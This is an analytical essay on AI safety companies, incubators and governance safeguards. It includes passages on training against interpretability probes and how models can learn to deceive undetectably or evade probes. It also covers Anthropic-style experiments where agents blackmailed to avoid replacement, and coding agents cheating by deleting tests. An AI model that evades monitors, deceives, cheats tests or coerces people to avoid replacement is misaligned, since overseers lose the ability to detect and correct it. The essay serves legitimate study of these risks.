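Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models to help customers understand and change them. In February 2026 it announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic among the company's partners, and reports that Goodfire found a new kind of biomarker for Alzheimer's disease by studying another company's medical model. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, used to lead a research team at Google DeepMind. In *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, he described the company as a public benefit corporation and safety as fundamental to its mission.

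The funding came with a plan to use interpretability while training models. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by McGrath, gives the example of a model trained on many texts in which somebody does mathematics while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire wants to break each training step into labelled parts, such as "mathematics" and "pirate speech", and let the model learn only the parts that people want, which it calls intentional design.

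The method could be useful for alignment, because people often can't predict what else a model will learn from its training data. But many safety researchers want to keep interpretability as an independent check.

Suppose a developer trains 100 models and 20 of them are deceptive. A probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, catches 18 of the 20 with no false alarms. If the developer discards those 18, only 2 of the remaining 82 models are deceptive, or about 2%. Now suppose the developer instead uses the probe in training, and penalises a model whenever the probe raises an alarm. Ten of the 20 become honest, and the other ten learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. This halves the number of deceptive models, but all 100 now pass, so the developer can't find the 10% that are still deceptive.

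McGrath accepts that this is a problem and proposes using one set of interpretability methods for training and another for testing. Training methods run constantly, so they need to take little compute. A test before release happens once, so it can use slower and more thorough methods. McGrath also admits that this separation is limited because many of the tools rest on the same assumptions about how models store information. A model that learns to evade one may therefore evade others.

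Goodfire tried a safer version of the method on hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview from March 2026, McGrath explained that the probe read a frozen copy of the original model while another copy was in training. Changes to the trained copy's internal activity therefore couldn't mislead the probe directly, and that copy could affect the result only through the words it wrote. Hallucinations fell by half, and the probe still worked on the trained model. Goodfire confirmed the improvement with a separate AI that checked the facts on the web.

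A study by the research group FAR AI, released a few days later, tested a wider range of set-ups. In some of them, models did learn to evade the probe, particularly when the probe was poor or the training signal passed directly through it. Hallucinations are also easier to study than deception, because anyone can look up whether a statement is true but not whether a model meant to deceive. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, said in the interview that he wouldn't currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive. McGrath wouldn't yet use them on a leading developer's main training run either.

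Outside researchers disagreed about how worried to be. One who had worked on similar methods pointed out that all training rewards an imperfect measure of what people want, and that nobody has shown this is worse when the measure is based on a model's internal activity rather than its behaviour. The researcher added that no existing lie detector was good enough to trust, so critics were protecting a check that might never work. A critic replied that the important thing was to keep one detector out of training, because a developer that trains only on behaviour can still look inside the model to see whether the problem has really gone. The critic also expected developers to adopt any useful method unless somebody proved that it hid problems, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

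These positions are closer than they seem, because nearly everyone in the argument wants more experiments, and Goodfire agrees that developers shouldn't use the method on their most powerful models yet. It is harder to know whether a company that needs to sell something would report a bad result and stop.

### Who would buy Goodfire's methods

The argument about Goodfire's customers began when *themanxloiner's shortform* asked whether the company's $150 million funding round was a big deal. A critic answered that Goodfire's whole value was in measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement, which would make interpretability harder for everyone. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought this was only one of the company's several directions and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this.

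McGrath also thought the leading AI developers would be terrible customers, because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any deal would be so large that the developer would rather build the technology itself. But McGrath wouldn't rule out selling to them. Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools, which seem harmless, or a training method that had passed demanding tests, since an alignment method only helps if the people building powerful AI use it. McGrath did promise that Goodfire wouldn't work on self-improving superintelligence.

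The critic welcomed these answers but still couldn't see how investors expected to make money without selling to the big developers, and thought one of those developers would probably buy the whole company. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times during the summer, while staff were investigating how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* said the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership.

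OpenAI apparently wanted to understand why its models had misbehaved, a use of interpretability that Goodfire's critics favour. The talks show that the critic's prediction was realistic, but not that OpenAI wanted to train on interpretability or that Goodfire changed any research to attract an offer. A new owner could also ignore McGrath's conditions, because a chief scientist's public statements wouldn't bind it.

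Goodfire is a clearer example of private results. In the March interview, McGrath said the company held back some of its work for both commercial and safety reasons, and that this felt unnatural for a scientist. The safety concern is that a method can't be withdrawn after publication if it turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much of the work is withheld for commercial reasons. It would help if Goodfire showed the withheld results to independent safety researchers who don't compete with it.

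The critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that some of these agreements were secret. McGrath replied that the standard paperwork no longer included such a clause. He declined to discuss details and accepted that this would make the company harder to trust. The critic therefore wanted someone outside the company to study how training on interpretability affects the tools.

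Goodfire still publishes. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, described how Goodfire had used its open models to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. Goodfire also has a commercial reason to keep interpretability working as a check on models, since it sells tools that monitor models in use. Balsam pointed out in the interview that Goodfire would ruin one of its own products if its training methods made models impossible to monitor. This gives the company a good reason to protect the checks its customers buy, but not necessarily those needed for much stronger models.

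### Selling training environments to AI developers

Mechanize and Calaveras, the two companies Kidd said grew out of AI safety, sell training environments or similar material. A training environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring. For example, a coding agent might receive a faulty program and earn a point if the repaired version passes its tests. The developer runs the task thousands of times and strengthens whatever behaviour earns points.

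Some environments could have a safety purpose. For example, one could allow the agent to pass by deleting the tests, but deduct points if it does. A founder could argue that developers will buy environments anyway, so some should teach honesty. This fits Kidd's view that safety researchers should try to reduce the cost of safer AI at every stage.

Habryka, by contrast, guessed in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that companies selling such environments to the big developers would mostly make things worse. He wasn't confident of this, but he was fairly confident that they wouldn't make things much better. One reason to agree is that a coding agent that doesn't cheat is also a better product, so a developer may buy the environment to increase sales. The agent might also learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating that the scoring can detect.

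Researchers could test the safety label by training one copy of a model in the safety environment and another in an ordinary coding environment of the same difficulty, then giving both new opportunities to cheat. The label would be fair if the first copy cheated much less and both coded equally well. Neither Kidd nor Habryka cited such an experiment, so for now the label mostly reflects the seller's intent.

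Mechanize also prompted a wider argument in 2025. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a founder from Coordinal Research, which was working on automating safety research, described spending three years trying to find a business that would help safety. The founder had trouble finding important safety work with a large enough market outside computer security and model testing. The options were to stay out of startups, build something that sold easily but didn't address the important problems, or start a controversial company and trust their own judgement. Other people's advice didn't help much, since the same person might call an idea good one month and harmful the next.

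This is some of the best evidence that sales affect the choice of problems, because it comes from someone making the choice. It also suggests that much of the effect happens before a company exists. A founder who rejects an important idea because nobody would buy it never has to change direction later, so a study of how companies' research changes over time would miss this effect.

Habryka thought almost all startups were good for the world, including those that use AI to make art or music. He thought the harmful ones usually tried to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. He worried that people in AI safety would be unusually drawn to these startups, because they expected powerful AI before most investors did and could profit from expecting it early. If he is right, the danger comes less from customers than from founders who use their concern about AI to judge what will make money.

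Another commenter said every for-profit company started by safety-conscious people had been harmful, then narrowed the claim to companies building general-purpose frontier AI. A third listed Goodfire and Conjecture among the helpful companies. People who follow the field closely disagree about the same companies, so it would be hard to count how many have been harmful.

### How funding can decide the legal form

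Some organisations change their legal form to suit the money available. Luthien started as a non-profit and came through Catalyze Impact, which welcomed that structure. It then joined Seldon Lab, which requires a for-profit structure, and became a public benefit corporation.

Luthien had other reasons besides the accelerator's rule. It was still waiting for the American tax authorities to decide whether donors could deduct their gifts, and it wanted to release products quickly because businesses were rapidly adopting coding agents. So the rule may only have sped up the change. But a founder who needs money in January will find it hard to refuse an investor in the hope of a grant in June, even if a non-profit would suit the research better.

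Founders can also move towards non-profit status. When the Coordinal founder wrote about the three years of searching, the organisation had spent two months doing so, but was still considering whether a company could bring more money into the field.

Apollo Research was a better-established organisation when it became a PBC in January 2026. It said that demand for its research and testing was growing quickly, and that it didn't think a non-profit could meet that demand on a large enough scale. It hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer to the new company, and paid the non-profit that amount. Donors had funded the work, so without the payment the new shareholders would have received it for nothing. Donations still fund Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

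Apollo has continued to publish research and warn about AI since the change. In autumn 2026, it proposed giving outside evaluators lasting, deep access to AI developers' systems, and published an account of Hobbhahn's testimony to the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Commercial pressure doesn't seem to have silenced Apollo, although warnings like this also help sell monitors. Less than a year has passed, too little time to see whether its research will gradually shift toward what its customers want.

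### Mission seats, founder votes and Anthropic's trust

These companies have tried to protect their purpose by limiting investors' power. Apollo has reserved the third seat on its board for a "mission director", and the sixth for another once the board grows that large. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission before other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his work on AI 2027. The board now has three members, so the other two can outvote him. On a board of six, two mission directors would need two more votes for a majority. Apollo's announcement doesn't say who appoints mission directors or who can dismiss them.

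Luthien's charter also allows an independent organisation to elect a director, but nobody has filled the seat and there is no deadline for doing so. Its founders have shares with seven votes each. If investors' shares carry one vote each, the founders keep a majority of the votes until they own less than one-eighth of the company:

7 × 1/8 = 1 × 7/8

Luthien compares its empty seat to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 gives the trust far more power than Apollo gives its mission directors. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders can keep that vote even after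 giving away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged. They lose it if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| PBC status | Shareholders insisting that directors consider only profit | Directors persuading themselves that the most profitable work also serves the public |
| Apollo's mission seats | The board making a major decision without hearing an independent objection | The other directors outvoting the objection, or researchers gradually choosing easier projects to sell |
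| Luthien's founder shares | Early investors outvoting the founders | The founders changing their own minds |
| Luthien's empty board seat | Nothing until someone fills it | Any decision made before then |
| Anthropic's trust | Shareholders choosing most of the board | The trustees approving a harmful strategy, or an amendment reducing the trust's power |
| Anthropic's founder vote | Public shareholders forcing through a sale or a change of policy | The founders themselves wanting faster growth |

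The safeguards are strongest against a sudden demand from investors, such as an order to close a research team or accept a takeover. They protect much less against ordinary dependence on revenue. Anthropic's shareholders can't outvote its founders, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock. At a small company, losing the largest customer could change the research within months without a shareholder vote.

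Founder control also doesn't protect against the founders themselves. It keeps a careful founder in charge against investors' wishes, but it does the same for a reckless one. Independent directors and trustees protect better against founders, provided they understand the research well enough to notice when it changes and the company can't easily replace them.

As a safeguard, Conjecture's critics suggested giving an independent board voting control once the company raised more than a set amount or powerful AI seemed close. The founders and investors would keep their financial shares. This would let a small startup act quickly and restrict it only once the stakes had grown, but a company might delay or redefine the triggering event.

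A commenter on the 2025 discussion proposed instead limiting how much founders and investors could gain. A startup could sell someone the right to buy it for $1 billion. If its value later rose to $3 billion, the holder could still buy it for $1 billion and would gain the other $2 billion. The founders and investors would therefore have little financial reason to take dangerous risks in pursuit of enormous growth. Someone objected that OpenAI had tried capping its investors' profits and that this hadn't worked. The commenter answered that OpenAI's cap was as high as 100 times the investment, which had encouraged plans that might reach it. A lower cap might avoid this, but it would drive away venture investors, who depend on a few huge successes.

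### Distorting incentives in non-profits

Defenders of safety companies can fairly reply that non-profits face these pressures too. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one cause of safety-washing, because researchers seeking money from a safety donor have a reason to describe capability work as safety. They also blame public relations at companies, and a habit of counting anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research. That habit affects both companies and non-profits.

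Commercial interests may affect a research organisation even if it has no shareholders or customers of its own. A possible example is EleutherAI, a research collective that Conjecture's chief executive had helped to found. EleutherAI wanted to make large language models available for safety research, and companies gave it the computing power to train them. One of these companies then used EleutherAI's models in a commercial service. Conjecture's critics suspected that the need to please such sponsors had limited EleutherAI's safety work, though they presented this as a guess.

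Pressure from donors still differs from pressure from customers. Donors who want safer AI will probably stop giving if they discover they were misled and their grant paid for capability work, while customers who buy a safety product and get a more capable model may be delighted. This gives non-profits an advantage only if their donors can tell safety work from capability work, which the benchmark studies show is hard.

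The known cases are also few and unrepresentative. Conjecture, Goodfire and Mechanize are in this section because people argued about them, Calaveras because Kidd happened to name it, and Apollo and Luthien because they changed their legal form. A company that kept to its original research plan would seldom prompt an argument, and one that quietly abandoned its plan might not either. These cases therefore can't show how often commercial pressure changes research. To estimate that, someone would have to take every safety organisation founded in a given year, record what each planned to study, and compare the companies with the non-profits several years later. Founders with ideas that sell are more likely to choose a company, so the comparison would have to match organisations that began with similar plans.

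## What alignment incubators have produced

Most alignment incubators have evaluated their own work, publishing how many organisations they helped, how much money those organisations raised and how much participants liked the programme. Refine is unusual because its leader also checked the results against its research aim.

### Refine's score of zero

Conjecture started Refine to produce conceptual researchers with their own, radically different agendas, rather than more people working on established ones. Shimi looked for resourceful people who thought in ways unusual for the field. A few weeks after the five participants finished, Shimi reviewed what each was doing. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, another had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more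 training before working on alignment directly. In Conjecture's account of the programme, Shimi scored these results as 0 out of 5.

All five participants, by contrast, said in an exit survey that they would highly recommend Refine and had got more out of it than they would have from their likely alternative. Between them they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting. Refine failed at its purpose despite its participants' approval, which is a good reason to be careful with later programmes whose main evidence is participant ratings.

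Shimi also asked alignment researchers, several of whom thought the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. But some participants had already worked in alignment, and other researchers were critical. Shimi gave the praise extra weight because people in this field are so negative by default. That may be fair, but discounting criticism while counting praise will nearly always produce a favorable assessment.

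Shimi attributed the failure to recruitment, selection and teaching. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups where people already discussed AI safety, so the applicants were alike, and it had no chance of attracting a linguist or a sociologist. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in people from other sciences, did better but also struggled to attract social scientists. The selectors needed people who wanted to start on conceptual alignment at once, could stand the strain of working alone, had their own ideas and could change their minds after a mistake. Most participants did well on these criteria overall, but each was weak on at least one.

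Most of the teaching time went to feedback and Shimi's own ideas about method. Shimi would now begin with a brief survey of existing research and an early attempt to find gaps in each participant's understanding of the problem. This would partly return to conventional training. Refine was based on the belief that newcomers could do without much of that training.

Shimi then began to doubt the aim itself, because creating new researchers leaves the hardest question, what has to be done to solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi thought this might be sensible for someone with plenty of time or no ideas, but had a plan and preferred to work on it. The objection applies to every programme in this section, since an incubator helps other people pursue a direction, but somebody still has to find the right one.

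One cohort of five doesn't show that an incubator for research agendas can't work. Shimi thought Refine never really tested the idea, because it recruited from the usual places. A few weeks is also very early to look for a radically new agenda. When a commenter asked whether someone should run a second version, Shimi expected other programmes to cover most of what Refine had offered, except perhaps reaching people from very different backgrounds.

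### What Catalyze Impact promised its donors

In a proposal on Manifund in late 2023, Catalyze Impact asked for $635,000 to run a three-month programme for up to 20 people, with two months in London. It planned to match researchers with entrepreneurs and have a panel of experts with differing opinions judge the research proposals. By the middle of 2024 it had raised about $130,000, half the minimum it had said a reduced version would need. The programme it ran that winter included one month in London instead of the planned two.

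Kidd gave money to the project and advised it without pay, but had reservations. Most of the team had little experience of building organisations, and none had much experience of choosing AI safety projects to fund. Kidd also thought there might not be enough senior researchers to lead many new organisations, and suggested a small trial before anything larger. The pilot, which was roughly that trial, attracted more than 200 applicants and produced eleven organisations, according to Catalyze Impact's *Catalyze is hiring* (2025).

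Its most ambitious target was for at least 30% of the eleven organisations, meaning four, to raise more than $1 million each within a year. Catalyze Impact's closing report gives early sums for three: nearly $190,000 for Luthien, $110,000 for Coordinal Research and $15,000 for Wiser Human, all from its own circle of donors. The programme very probably missed this target, but the target was also a poor one. When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven, only TamperSec was seeking more than $1 million. Netholabs gave no figure, and the others wanted between $50,000 and about $700,000. The programme could have met the target only if some organisations had raised far more than they said they needed.

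Catalyze Impact also hoped for good research within two years, by early 2027, such as at least four papers at leading machine-learning conferences. The one study documented so far is a preprint from Wiser Human. Several of the other organizations were building products or services, and conference papers would be an odd way to judge them.

A third target was for 60% of participants to find a cofounder and still be working with that person four months later. The introductions name sixteen founders. Seven were on their own, and Wiser Human's two founders had already started a financial technology company together. The other seven could have met their cofounders in the programme, and two of the solo founders later teamed up, which raises the possible total to nine. That is 56%, just short of the target, unless others found partners later. Counting any participants who left without an organisation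 would lower the figure.

Participants rated the programme highly, estimating on average that it had moved them forward by about eleven months. After the online phase, 66% said their time had been at least three times as valuable as it would otherwise have been, and 85% said so after the London phase.

### The eleven organisations

The table lists the founders' plans alongside what they and others have reported since. Two of the eleven organisations merged and share a row. A dash means that Catalyze Impact's closing report gives no sum or outcome. It does not imply that the organisation has closed.

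| Organisation and purpose | Legal form | Money sought | Money raised | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human: safeguards for AI agents | Probably non-profit | $400,000 | $15,000 in early donations | Published a study of ten models; active in 2026 |
| Lyra Research and Vectis AI, merged as Coordinal Research: automated safety research | Company | $100,000 and $400,000 | $125,000 | Built a research platform; dormant since 2026 |
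| Luthien: AI control software | Non-profit, then PBC | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 in early donations | Released free software; its founder has started something else |
| TamperSec: tamper-proof box for AI hardware | Company | Up to $1.5 million | — | Had venture backing by November 2025 |
| Netholabs: brain recordings for emulating brains | Company | No figure | — | A startup directory lists it |
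| AI Leadership Collective: fellowships for staff at AI developers | Non-profit | $264,000 | Seed funding for a later project | One founder moved into safety communications |
| More Light: protection for insiders who speak out | Non-profit | About $700,000 | — | — |
| Live Theory: research methods that adapt to context | Non-profit at first | $100,000 to $500,000 | — | — |
| Anchor Research: tests of long-running AI agents | Probably non-profit | $50,000 to $200,000 | — | — |
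| Aintelope: safety mechanisms modelled on biology | Non-profit | 475,000, currency unstated | — | Planned two or three papers by the end of 2025 |

Not all eleven organizations do alignment research. More Light offers legal and security help, and Netholabs describes itself as a neuroscience startup whose ultimate goal is uploading human minds. Both may be worthwhile, but a donor who paid for alignment research shouldn't count all eleven as new alignment research groups.

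Wiser Human is the clearest research success so far. Its founders planned to write a general method for working out how an AI agent might cause harm and which safeguards would fail. While drafting it, they saw that Anthropic had published experiments in which AI agents at a simulated company sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. The founders realised that their draft left out the conflicts that set off this misbehaviour, and that they couldn't recommend safeguards nobody had tested. So they tested safeguards first, as they explain in *Develop technical framework for human control mechanisms for agentic AI systems*.

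Wiser Human's founders borrowed measures that companies use against disloyal employees, such as giving an agent someone it can report a problem to instead of acting alone. In about 66,000 trials on ten models, these measures greatly reduced blackmail in every model but didn't eliminate it. The founders spent the whole grant on computing. They call the study an early proof of concept, which seems right, because success in Anthropic's scenario doesn't show that the measures would restrain an agent with subtler ways to achieve its goals. In 2026 Wiser Human was inviting outside contributors to run further experiments.

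Wiser Human changed direction for a good reason without having any customers. Another organisation's published experiment gave it that reason, as the restaurant owners did for the invented forecasting company. This was possible because an experiment could answer the question.

Luthien is harder to judge. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, left the programme with a single $150,000 seed grant, which made up most of Luthien's early funding, according to Dhyani's request for more. Luthien released a free platform for monitoring and restricting AI models, became a public benefit corporation and joined Seldon Lab. Dhyani now describes Luthien as previous work and has started Separatrix, which aims to get people to cooperate with reasonably well-aligned AIs to prevent catastrophes. Other developers can still use Luthien's software, and whether the project counts as a failure, a pivot or a finished job depends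 on how many do.

### How Coordinal closed

Coordinal Research formed when Ronak Mehta's Lyra Research merged with Vectis AI. In a testimonial for the incubator Catalyze Impact, Mehta couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the programme. This is about as strong as a statement of an incubator's impact gets, but Coordinal has since stopped work.

Mehta, who went through Catalyze Impact's programme in the winter of 2024/25, later published an account of what went wrong. Mehta had planned a system that would let a researcher type an instruction, such as a request to repeat a published experiment with one change, and have AI agents write the code, run it and return a report. An investor put in $125,000 in 2025. More than half went on computing and contractors, and the rest could cover two salaries in the San Francisco Bay Area for at most six months. Mehta parted from one cofounder in October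 and from the next in January. Meanwhile, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made an early part of the system obsolete.

In early 2026 Mehta made a last attempt to show that the system worked, using RE-Bench, a set of tasks that test how well AI does research engineering. A score of 1 matches a reference solution, and the system's average rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. Newer models soon did as well without the system. A friend who tried the app couldn't work out how to use it, and Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget because Mehta had too little research experience.

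The RE-Bench result was the easiest of Coordinal's achievements to measure, but it is a capability result. A system that is better at AI research can help anyone in the field, and it would have favoured safety only if safety researchers had used it more than others did. A donor who judged Coordinal by that score could have mistaken a gain in capability for progress on safety.

Mehta also concludes that AI developers will build most safety tools anyway, and faster than a small outside group can. Mehta adds that a grant too small for the job may be worse than none, because it keeps a founder going without letting them finish. Mehta also went through 5050, an accelerator with a group for AI safety companies. Everyone in that group found that strong funding meant giving up much of their safety vision. In hindsight, Mehta thinks personal funding and a loose connection to an existing group might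 have been better than having an organisation.

As the founder of a failed company, Mehta has an obvious motive to blame the funding system, but also accepts much of the blame for attempting three jobs at once and showing the product to hardly anyone. The complaint about small grants should especially worry Catalyze Impact, whose donors offered new groups about as much as Coordinal raised.

The founder model worked at Coordinal in one respect, since the attempt cost investors little and its founder was free to do something else after about eighteen months. But the attempt ended because of money problems and exhaustion, and nobody found out whether automated safety research would have helped with alignment.

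### Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and the newer programmes

Seldon Lab's first batch included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs. Seldon reports that its companies together raised more than $10 million and signed contracts with developers including Anthropic and xAI.

When a commenter asked what would have happened without the accelerator, one of its founders, Esben Kran, gave a more modest answer. He said Seldon had been responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment, which is less than 6% of the $10 million. Workshop Labs also credited it with the success of a funding round, whose size Kran didn't mention. Seldon helped with hiring and business models, and stopped an investor Kran considered predatory. He thought the investor might have had a 40% chance of ruining one company's mission within two years, though nobody can check that figure. Seldon had less influence over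 the companies' direction because the founders had strong opinions, which Kran thought were mostly good.

The answer suggests that an accelerator can help with sales, money and governance, roughly as one would expect from people with business experience. It offers little evidence about research. A contract with an AI developer shows that the developer wanted the product, as with Apollo's monitor.

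Halcyon Futures has a more impressive list. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd credited it with helping to launch Goodfire, Transluce, Lucid Computing, AIUC, Seismic, AVERI and Fathom. Investors have valued Goodfire at more than $1 billion. But Kidd didn't explain what Halcyon had done for each organization, and this is especially hard to work out because Halcyon looks for accomplished people, who are the most likely to raise money and hire a team without help. Its list may therefore reflect skill at choosing founders more than an ability to improve them, though that skill is still useful to a donor deciding whom to fund.

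Kidd also recommends the Constellation Incubator but gives no results for it. At least one company, Mawby's, followed BlueDot's first Incubator Week, though a five-day event can hardly explain much of what a founder does in the following year.

Surplus is too new to have a track record. Its first batch was not due to finish until October 2026, and software needs more than a few weeks to find regular users. Even very good results would not settle whether startup-style founder models suit alignment research, because the tools and websites Chen wants can succeed without producing any of it.

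### Who gets the credit

The programmes' records overlap too much to be added together. Dhyani went through MATS before Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, so three programmes can claim Luthien. Mehta went through MATS, Catalyze Impact and 5050. Lucid Computing appears on both Seldon's list and Halcyon's. TamperSec had support from Catalyze Impact, Impact Academy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a programme run by the startup investor Entrepreneur First. Each may have helped, but if TamperSec succeeds, all four could claim it as their achievement.

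Many of these people might have founded something without an incubator. Kidd's figure of about 10% for MATS alumni roughly indicates how often trained researchers do so with little encouragement. The rate must be higher among people who apply to an incubator, because they already want to start an organisation. If 40% of Catalyze Impact's participants would have gone ahead anyway, it would be wrong to credit the programme with all eleven organisations, even if the founders are grateful for its help.

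Participants' own estimates are the only published attempt to deal with this, and they are weak evidence. Someone who has just spent three months in a programme, made friends there and received money from its donors will find it hard to judge what they would have done without it. Counting the estimated eleven months as a benefit also assumes that starting sooner is better, but a founder who starts early with the wrong plan can lose time. A commenter on Catalyze Impact's original announcement warned that it is much better to create a great organisation slowly than a mediocre one quickly, and that the same people could end up doing either.

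The same commenter urged Catalyze Impact to gather as much data as possible, and to ask donors to fund this properly, because feedback on the most important kinds of progress is sparse or absent. None of the programmes appears to have published results for a comparison group. In 2022 Shimi knew of no statistics on earlier training programmes for conceptual researchers, and in 2025 Kidd was still only suggesting a study comparing programmes over time.

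### A fair test

The cheapest useful study would compare the people Catalyze Impact nearly accepted in 2024 with those it only just accepted. If the near misses have founded as many organisations and done equally good research, the programme probably made little difference to borderline applicants. Two years have passed, so Catalyze Impact could look up the results now.

The two groups would still differ slightly, since the selectors preferred one of them. A lottery would remove that problem. An incubator would accept its strongest applicants and reject its weakest as usual, then draw lots among the rest. It would lose little by doing this, because its ranking of the applicants in the middle is mostly guesswork.

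One cohort would be far too small. If 40% of the lottery's winners had a working organisation two years later, compared with 20% of the losers, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each round drew lots among twenty people for ten places, that would take eight rounds, which four incubators could complete in a year by running two each.

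The researchers should follow people rather than organisations, because a list of new organisations would miss a rejected applicant who joins METR and does excellent work there. Such work shows what founders could have done instead of starting an organisation. Every person in both groups would submit their best work from the period, whether they did it as a founder, an employee or alone. Outside experts would rate the work with names, employers and acknowledgements removed. The field is so small that they would recognise some of it, and they should say when they do.

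The choice of experts could decide the result. Kidd and Habryka might each name half the panel, and the researchers would publish the two halves' ratings separately. If both halves preferred the winners' work, the programme would have passed a hard test. If only Kidd's half did, donors would at least learn that the answer depends on their view of alignment. The experts should also record work that seems likely to do harm, so that a group like Coordinal doesn't get a top rating for making AI better at AI research.

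Rating people's work would cost much less than incubating them. If three experts each spent three hours on each person's work, rating 160 people would take 1,440 hours and cost $144,000 at $100 an hour. Catalyze Impact's original budget for one programme was more than four times that.

A variation could test the claim about speed. An incubator could randomly assign some of its strongest applicants to start either immediately or six months later, then compare the two groups' progress shortly before the second group starts. If participants are right about the eleven months, the first group should be clearly ahead.

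The lottery covers only borderline applicants, which seriously limits what it can show. Supporters of the founder model expect most of the value to come from a few exceptional people, whom a programme would accept outright. Even a study of 160 people might include none of them, and one brilliant founder in either group could outweigh everyone else. Habryka's proposed five-year bet on the seven organisations linked to Halcyon comes closer to testing that expectation, but to be useful to donors, its panel would also have to look at people Halcyon considered and didn't back.
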